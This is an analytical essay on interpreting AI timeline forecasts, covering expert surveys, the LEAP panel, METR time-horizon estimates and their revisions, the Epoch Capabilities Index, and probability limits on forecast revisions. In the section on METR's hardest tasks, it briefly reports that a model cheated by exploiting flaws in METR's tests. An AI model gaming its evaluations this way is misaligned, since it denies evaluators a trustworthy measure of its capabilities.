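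However, survey results can depend heavily on the venue. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) put the same questions to people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found statistically significant differences between the conferences on every forecast. People at the HLAI conference, on human-level AI, gave earlier dates and were less uncertain about them. A researcher who surveyed a general machine-learning conference one year and HLAI the next would have recorded a large change of opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

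When separate surveys are put on one chart, differences between their respondents can be mistaken for changes in expert opinion. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from late November 2024 to January 2025 and included a question on HLMI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. The earlier surveys gave 2060 and then 2047, so a reader who saw all three dates on a chart could conclude that experts had brought their forecasts forward by another 17 years in little more than a year. But most of the respondents to the latest survey were not established researchers. About three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Epoch AI describes their outlook as common among people who work on AI safety. The 2030 figure is also a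 median of individual answers, whereas 2047 comes from an average curve. Some of the 17 years may well reflect a change in expert opinion, but we can't tell how much from these two surveys.

Surveying the same people again removes the effect of changing respondents, but it usually leaves far fewer people to compare. In late 2019 a team surveyed AI researchers, including some who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these repeat respondents' aggregate date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The full 2019 sample, asked about a slightly easier milestone, gave 2060, so comparing the full samples would have shown almost no change since 2016. The repeat respondents' 14-year shift was not statistically significant, which the team thought was probably because there were so few of them.

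### LEAP's comparison of the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to survey the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it for at least three years, repeating some questions annually. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. There are also prizes for accuracy, which the institute measures with proper scoring rules. Under these rules, people can expect to score best by reporting what they really believe.

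Murphy and colleagues compared the experts who responded with those they had set out to recruit. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the target group but 8% of respondents. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for most of this imbalance, and their main results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for traits the researchers recorded, so it would not help if, within each of these groups, people who expect rapid progress were more likely to reply.

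A panel also loses members. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by another 4% before the third. If people who expected little from AI lost interest and left, the panel's average would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

For Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed Wave 1 in the summer of 2025. The repeated question asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, not when AGI would arrive, as the title of the institute's write-up, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, might suggest. Panelists answered using Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of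 the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Each panelist spread 100% of probability across the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

Over the nine months, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The average among members of the public who answered both times hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The level that each person thought most likely followed the same pattern. Among the matched experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

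These averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. About 74% of participants ended within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Most of the large changes cancelled out, so the modest rise in the average over nine months does not mean that everyone raised their forecast slightly.

The comparison is good evidence that the people who stayed on the panel now expect AI to matter more by 2040. It can't show what the people who left would have said. It also can't show how far anyone's AGI date moved, since someone may now expect a bigger impact by 2040 without having changed that date.

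### Questions about what the panel will say

On some of LEAP's questions, forecasters predict the panel's own future opinions. The institute does this because there will be no official answer to a question like "Was AI progress rapid?", and it needs an agreed answer to score the forecasts and award prizes for them. But these forecasts are easy to misread, and the institute misread one in November 2025.

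The question, from Wave 1, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

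A predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. In LEAP's case the two numbers can differ in either direction, depending on how well the forecaster expects the panel to judge. Each of these three forecasters should answer 23%, because that is the average share they expect:

| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Forecaster's probability of rapid progress |
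|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Only the forecaster who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct gives an answer equal to their own probability. The 23% alone is not enough to work out the other two forecasters' probabilities.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, found the error within days of the report's release. Bouchard first objected that the report left out the words "best matching", which the institute quickly agreed to restore, and then pointed out that the question did not ask for probabilities. One of the report's authors initially defended the wording, but a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, also argued the point with the team, and by December 2 the institute had corrected the report and its own forum post. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

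The correction fixed the description of the question but could not change how respondents had read it. One superforecaster who took the survey said that he, too, had read it as asking for a probability. Others probably did the same, since the scenarios ran to several pages and the report's own authors had mixed up the two readings. The 23% is therefore probably a mix of predicted vote shares and personal probabilities in unknown proportions. The institute argued that its main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18, and that seems fair. But it was the question closest to what most readers wanted to know, and people had already begun quoting the figure.

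The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on the panel's future opinion, but its first part asks for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The second part asks when this would happen, which separates doubts about whether it will happen from doubts about timing. The superforecasters' median answers, 80% and 2047, were almost the same as the experts' 80% and 2050.

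The definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up gives a different definition, based on beating the best humans at the vast majority of such tasks. Even with a clear definition, forecasters are predicting when the panel will agree that it has been met. If members take three years to be persuaded, the forecast date should be three years after AGI arrives. Forecasters also have to guess who will still be on the panel in 2050.

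An earlier tournament, the XPT, relied on a single judge for its AGI question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters' median forecast in 2022 was a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. A panel vote depends less on one person's standards or on that person living long enough to judge. But because the judge changed, the difference between the 20.5% forecast and the LEAP superforecasters' answers in 2026 is not a safe measure of how much superforecasters changed their minds.

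LEAP's 2050 date is also close to the 2023 survey's 2047 date for HLMI, but mostly by coincidence. The 2047 date covers physical as well as mental work, assumes that science continues undisrupted, and comes from averaging respondents' whole probability curves. The 2050 date leaves out physical work, depends on a vote, and is the median of the dates people gave assuming the vote succeeds before 2100.

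## When the measure of AI capability is revised

Forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizons depend on how METR measures those horizons, and METR revises its measurements. In 2026 it changed its tasks in January, corrected its curve-fitting in March and published an update with much longer tasks in November. Changes like these can move a projected date by months even if no AI system has improved.

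### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR runs a fixed suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and proceeds as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's human time. Where METR has no usable times, it takes an expert's estimate, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count as 29% of the 228 tasks.
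2. The AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight. Every attempt is a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic, that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has two adjustable numbers for each model. If t is a task's human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness, then

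chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness, so it depends heavily on β. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if β is 1, but only 30 minutes if β is 0.5.

The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar problems, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a family with one task, instead of nine times.

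METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by resampling the data. A computer draws task families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, refits the curve and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the interval.

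### What the interval leaves out

Resampling accounts for the uncertainty that comes from which tasks of a given kind happened to be included in the suite. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. But resampling cannot show how the results would change with tasks of a different kind, because it only reuses the tasks METR already has.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. METR tried eleven alternatives to the logistic curve, and the reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon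 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere, so extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but a doubling in 2023 and a doubling in 2026 may be quite different amounts of progress.

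Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high, since tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

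Most of these adjustments leave a model inside its published interval. That is modest reassurance, given how wide the intervals are.

### Version 1.1 and the March correction

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of the rest, increasing the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take humans at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which accounted for a small share of the changes.

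METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others mainly because they were no longer available, needed too much adaptation or had been far from the frontier when they came out. Three of the 14 show how unevenly the results moved:

| Model | Old suite (95% interval) | Version 1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
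| GPT-5 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 h (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) | +11% |

The added long tasks narrowed Opus 4.5's interval the most. Its upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for the earliest models instead of retesting them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the two versions measure slightly different things.

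Some of the excitement about faster progress came from comparing estimates for different periods. *METR Time Horizons*, a post with growth of ten times a year in its title, contrasts the new estimates with METR's old doubling time of seven months, or about 3.3 times a year. Ten times a year means a doubling every 110 days. But the seven-month figure covered 2019 to 2025, and the old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024. For that same post-2024 period, version 1.1 shortened the estimate from 109 days to 89.

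The March correction changed METR's curve fitting, not its tasks. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as of October 2026, gives 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6, first reported at about 14.5, and 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5. On the corrected figures, the newer model's horizon is 2.4 times the older one's. Dividing the original 14.5 hours by the corrected 4.9 would overstate the ratio as 3.0.

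### When a model solves the hardest tasks

A task suite can measure a model's time horizon precisely only if it includes tasks the model usually fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In some bootstrap rounds, the sample leaves out the few long tasks that the model failed. The fitted curve then declines only slightly over the range of the data and crosses 50% beyond the longest task, where the estimate depends only on the curve's assumed shape.

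The corrected intervals show the effect:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 3.2 |

In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6's time horizon, with an upper end of 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and thought it very hard to tell capability levels apart in that range. When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, because only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

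METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. Bootstrap intervals do not account for the choice of how to score those runs. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays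 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Comparing that work week with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would repeat the mistake of mixing versions, unless both figures come from the same tasks.

### Why overlapping error bars do not show agreement

The common practice of checking whether two measurements' error bars overlap misses many real differences. Suppose two independent estimates each have a standard error s. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96s either side, so the intervals just touch when the estimates are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s, rather than 2s, because independent errors seldom reach opposite extremes together. The estimates therefore differ by 3.92 / 1.41, or about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. If the true values were equal, a gap at least that large would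 occur less than 1% of the time.

The usual threshold for statistical significance is a difference of 1.96 times its standard error, or 2.77s here. At that threshold, the two intervals still overlap by 29% of their length.

Wide intervals can also overlap because neither measurement is precise. Opus 4.6's interval contains both 6 hours and 60 hours, so it overlaps with the interval of almost any strong model from early 2026, and this overlap is not evidence that the models were equally capable.

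The calculation changes again for models that attempted the same tasks. If the suite contains some unusually easy long tasks, every strong model looks better than it should, but dividing one model's horizon by another's removes much of this shared error. For two estimates with equal standard errors s and correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is s × √(2(1 − ρ)). When ρ = 0.8, this is 0.63s, less than half the value for independent errors.

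Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show how much this can matter. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates differ by 0.90, and their corrected intervals imply standard errors of about 0.34 and 0.62. If the errors were independent, the gap would be 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the newer model is better. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be 2.2, which is fairly good evidence. Both figures are rough because Opus 4.6's interval is lopsided. METR resamples separately for each model, and readers cannot work out the correlation from its published intervals. A better test would draw the same tasks for both models in every round of resampling and record the ratio of their horizons.

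Version 1.1 of METR's task suite gives a doubling time of 131 days. METR notes that this lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but adds that the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. Because 155 of the 228 tasks carried over from the old suite, 102 of them unaltered, chance should have moved the estimate much less than the interval allows. A result barely inside it therefore suggests a real difference between the suites. The old estimate of 165 days also falls outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

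### From a doubling time to a date

If horizons keep growing exponentially, the time they take to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours on either suite in late November 2025. A work month of 160 hours is 32 times as long, or five doublings, and a work year of 2,000 hours is 400 times as long, or about 8.6 doublings.

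| Doubling time | Basis | Work month | Work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 days | Old suite, models since 2023 | end of February 2028 | October 2029 |
| 131 days | Version 1.1, models since 2023 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | Version 1.1, models since 2024 | February 2027 | end of December 2027 |

Changing the suite brings the work month forward by almost six months and the work year forward by ten months, because each doubling takes 34 fewer days. Changing the period as well brings the work year forward by another year. Revising the starting level matters much less. The March correction lowered no recent model by more than 20%, and lowering the 5-hour starting level by that much would delay any target by about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at the 131-day rate.

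At these rates, the time horizon would reach 40 hours, a work week, in August 2026 at the fastest, late December 2026 at the middle rate and April 2027 at the slowest. METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra falls between the first two dates, but it comes from a different task suite.

Forecast dates also depend on the chosen target. If one forecaster requires a work month for automated coding and another requires a work year, their dates will be more than a year apart at the 131-day rate.

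### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks so that it doesn't depend on one suite. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method accounts for how hard each benchmark is, so a model can get a score even if it has taken only some of them. Nguyen and Fithian point out the drawback that an ECI score has no outside unit comparable to hours of human work.

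The method estimates all the scores jointly, so adding a benchmark or new models can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The scale is also a convention, since stretching every gap between scores by 10% would fit the results equally well but turn a trend of 14 points a year into 15.4. A gain in points is therefore meaningful only between scores from the same fit, and anyone who records a forecast in ECI points should save that day's full table of scores.

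Different versions of the index already exist. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's in-house version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The gap could come from faster recent progress or from differences between the two versions.

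Forecasters also convert between ECI points and time horizons. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points a year would mean one every 111 days. The 130-day figure is almost identical to METR's 131 days, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since the rule was fitted to models that METR had measured. The rule needs refitting if either scale changes.

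### Benchmark tasks and real work

Critics had long complained that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, called them contrived and objected that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group. Naam's November 2026 essay added figures from inside AI companies. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI agents handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

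Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used as the baseline. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and METR warns that staff who know the project would be faster. Naam accepts that this could account for up to a factor of ten, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. He also compares the company data with horizons inferred from another index, so the conversion may explain some of the remaining gap.

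The best reply to his claim about growth is that it depends on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task in March and October. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's type of curve through the two points gives rough horizons for both months:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
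| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moves, as Naam found, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The curve became shallower as it moved to the right. Agents got much better at long tasks, while the 80% crossing stayed among short tasks, where unclear instructions may cause more failures than length does. That crossing also lies far outside the two groups of tasks used here, so the implied 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they gave agents harder tasks of the same length, these success rates understate the progress.

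Naam is still right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much work an AI can take over today. OpenAI's agents succeed on only 25% of tasks that involve writing code for running its models, but on 79% of those that involve monitoring training runs, so no single horizon describes even one company's research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index.

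A growing gap affects a forecast more than a constant one. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they would reach any given length five doublings later, or about 1.8 years at the 131-day rate. If the gap keeps growing, the delay is longer for more distant targets. On the rough 50% figures, OpenAI's real-work horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's updated chart. The gap therefore seems to have widened during 2026, though by much less than the 80% figures suggest.

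## How far a consistent forecaster should expect to move

If two dates come from the same person and give the same statistic for the same milestone, the difference between them is a real change of mind. Readers then have to decide how much to hold it against the forecaster. One person who commented on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model wrote that moving from 2027 to 2031 was drastic enough to reduce their trust in the group somewhat, though 2027 had only ever been a most likely year. Probability theory limits how often a forecaster with consistent beliefs should expect to make large revisions, though it doesn't determine what anyone should believe about AI.

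### Today's probability is an average of tomorrow's

A consistent forecaster obeys the rules of probability. When she learns something, she adopts the probability she would earlier have given conditional on learning it. Say she gives a 40% chance that the Automated Coder arrives before 2030, and METR is about to publish new results. She thinks there is a 30% chance the results will show rapid growth, which would raise her probability to 75%, and a 70% chance they won't, which would lower it to 25%. Her expected future probability is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 40%, the same as her current one.

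The two figures always agree. Let A be any event, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible reports, exactly one of which will appear. A can happen together with e₁, or with e₂, and so on, so

P(A) = P(e₁) × P(A given e₁) + P(e₂) × P(A given e₂) + …

The right-hand side is the average of her possible future probabilities, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If the average were 55% while her current forecast was 40%, she should move to 55% without waiting for the report.

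A good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, although many people conclude otherwise. Carlsmith (2023) explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise her confidence to 100%. The likely small rise is balanced by a 1% chance that her confidence will fall to zero.

He also describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of killing the passenger, so her risk of death is 8%. She should be 80% confident that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, even though she will probably survive. Someone who thinks AGI likely and disaster unlikely may be in a similar position, growing more worried as AGI approaches and relaxing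 only afterwards. But the missing sign raises the passenger's estimate by only two points, so it couldn't explain a jump to 50%.

Carlsmith noticed that his forecast was inconsistent with how he expected to react to future evidence. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced, agentic systems would exist by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems arrive. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be considerably more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant, so by his own reasoning his 5% was too low. A forecaster of arrival dates can run the same check by listing the results she expects over the next year and asking what she would believe after each.

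### Why a median can drift later every year

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival before 2030, but not to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, and her median is 10 years away. The yearly chance must be about 6.7%, because ten years at that rate leave a 50% chance of no arrival. If a year passes without the milestone, her belief about the remaining wait doesn't change, so her median is still 10 years away and the median date has moved one year later.

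She could have predicted this with 93% confidence, but her forecasts are still consistent. Her probability of arrival by the original median date falls from 50% to 46.4% after the quiet year, and would have risen to 100% had the milestone arrived. These two values average 50%, her original forecast, when weighted by their probabilities of 93.3% and 6.7%. She also gives a 50% chance that the milestone won't arrive in the next ten years, in which case her median would stay ten years away throughout.

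The mean date should not move on average, provided the mean is finite. In this example the mean wait is about 14.9 years. A year without arrival moves the mean date one year later, while arrival in the first year would move it 13.9 years earlier, and these changes cancel when weighted by their probabilities. The median date also moves one year later after a year without arrival, but arrival would move it only 9 years earlier, so on average it moves about four months later each year.

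How fast a median should move depends on the shape of the forecast. For the forecaster with a lognormal distribution and a median of 8 years, a year in which she learns only that the milestone hasn't arrived moves the median date by less than three months. Five such years would move it from the start of 2035 to spring 2039. Her 80% interval would also widen slightly, from 28 years to 31, because those years would rule out the early dates but leave the long tail.

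A forecaster can therefore be consistent even if their range widens, but they shouldn't expect it to widen on average. A reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's model. One of the group's authors replied that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up if timelines turned out longer. Both claims are correct. By the law of total variance, the old variance equals the average new variance plus the variance of the new mean, so the average new variance cannot exceed the old one.

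Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that economic forecasters' stated variances shrink as the event approaches. Economists have an easier task, because next year's inflation figure comes out on a known date. An AI milestone has no such date, so a forecaster may be as uncertain after five years as she was at the start.

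### The limit on non-overlap

Although medians can drift, the martingale property still limits how often two of a forecaster's ranges should fail to overlap. Suppose her intervals leave probability a in each tail (10% for an 80% interval), and a new interval lies entirely later than the old one.

1. The old interval ended at some date U, and the forecaster gave probability a to arrival after U.
2. The new interval starts after U and leaves only a below its start. She must now give arrival after U a probability of at least 1 − a.
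3. Arrival after U is a fixed event, so when she made the first forecast, the average of her possible future probabilities for it was a.
4. Let q be the chance she then gave to a jump this large. The jumps alone contribute at least q × (1 − a) to that average, so q can be at most a / (1 − a).

The same argument applies to a new interval that lies entirely before the old one, so the chance that the two intervals don't overlap is at most 2a / (1 − a).

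| Interval | Probability in each tail | Most she should expect, one direction | Most she should expect, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 90% | 5% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

Carlsmith states the rule behind step 4 more generally, saying that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will grow x-fold. If a forecaster's old and new 80% intervals don't overlap, the probability of some event has risen from 10% to at least 90%. That is at least a ninefold rise, so the forecaster should have given it no more than a one-in-nine chance, or about 11%.

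The limit covers every later forecast as well as the next one. Under Doob's inequality, which *Defensive forecasting* applies to testing forecasters, a non-negative martingale has at most a 1/x chance of ever reaching x times its starting value. A consistent forecaster should therefore give at most a 22% chance that any of her future 80% intervals will fail to overlap today's. The limit holds for a starting forecast chosen in advance. A critic who searches all 45 pairs among ten published forecasts has many more chances to find two intervals that don't overlap.

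These are ceilings, and most forecasters should expect to stay far below them, because ordinary evidence changes a forecast less and leaves more doubt. To reach 22%, a forecaster would need to expect a one-in-nine chance of a report that put 90% of her probability just beyond the late end of her range, and a one-in-nine chance of a report that did the same at the early end. In every other case, she would have to become certain that the date lay inside the range.

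### When the new range is almost as wide as the old

If the forecasts follow bell curves, the calculation can be more exact. Let the old standard deviation be s and the new one r × s, so that r = 0.5 means the range has halved. By the law of total variance, the new centre differs from the old with variance s² − r²s². The intervals separate only if the centre moves by more than z(s + rs), where z is 1.28 for 80% intervals. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation of the shift gives

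z × √((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This is the number of standard deviations the shift must cover, and a table of the bell curve turns it into a chance of non-overlap:

| New width as a share of the old (r) | 50% intervals | 80% intervals | 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the date is known) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 12% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 4.3% | 0.01% | below 0.0001% |

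Suppose a forecaster has a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years. A year later her standard deviation is 4 years, so r is 0.8. She has learned only a little, so her mean should usually move by about 3 years (the square root of 25 − 16). For her old and new 80% intervals to separate, it has to move by 11.5 years. If she announces such a move while staying nearly as uncertain as before, she is implying that very little information changed her forecast almost completely.

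Overconfidence would be a much better explanation. Suppose her evidence really justified standard deviations of 10 and then 8 years, but she published figures half that size. The same evidence would then typically move her centre by 6 years, and an 11.5-year move would happen about 5% of the time instead of 0.01%. Under these assumptions, non-overlapping ranges are about 450 times as likely from the overconfident forecaster as from the consistent one. Even a reader who initially thought highly of her should then suspect that her first range was too narrow.

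The overlap of METR's error bars was a different problem because each measurement had its own error, whereas a later forecast is supposed to take into account everything the earlier one was based on.

These numbers depend on the forecast being a bell curve. The same calculation works for a lognormal forecast on a logarithmic scale, as long as both waits are measured from the same starting date and early arrival is unlikely enough to ignore. But a forecaster who saw a small chance of one decisive event, such as an international ban, could move a long way and stay uncertain. The 0.01% figure would not apply to her, though the 22% figure still would. Her explanation would be much more credible if she had mentioned the possibility of a ban in her first forecast.

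### Movement and the uncertainty it removes

Non-overlap uses only two forecasts. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops a test that uses every revision in a series. The test measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

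The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to p′, then movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

On average p′ equals p, so the right-hand side averages zero, and so does its sum over any number of revisions. Someone who keeps making large revisions without becoming more certain is probably doing something wrong.

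Here is the calculation for a forecaster whose probability that a milestone arrives before a fixed date goes 50%, 30%, 45%, 20%, 60%:

| Revision | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 30% to 45% | 0.0225 | −0.0375 | 0.0600 |
| 45% to 20% | 0.0625 | 0.0875 | −0.0250 |
| 20% to 60% | 0.1600 | −0.0800 | 0.2400 |
| Total | 0.2850 | 0.0100 | 0.2750 |

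This forecaster has moved a lot but is almost as unsure as when she started. A consistent forecaster who starts at 50% expects total movement of 0.25 by the time the answer is known. She has already moved 0.285 and, since she is now at 60%, should expect another 0.24. Most of the excess comes from her last revision, which tripled her probability.

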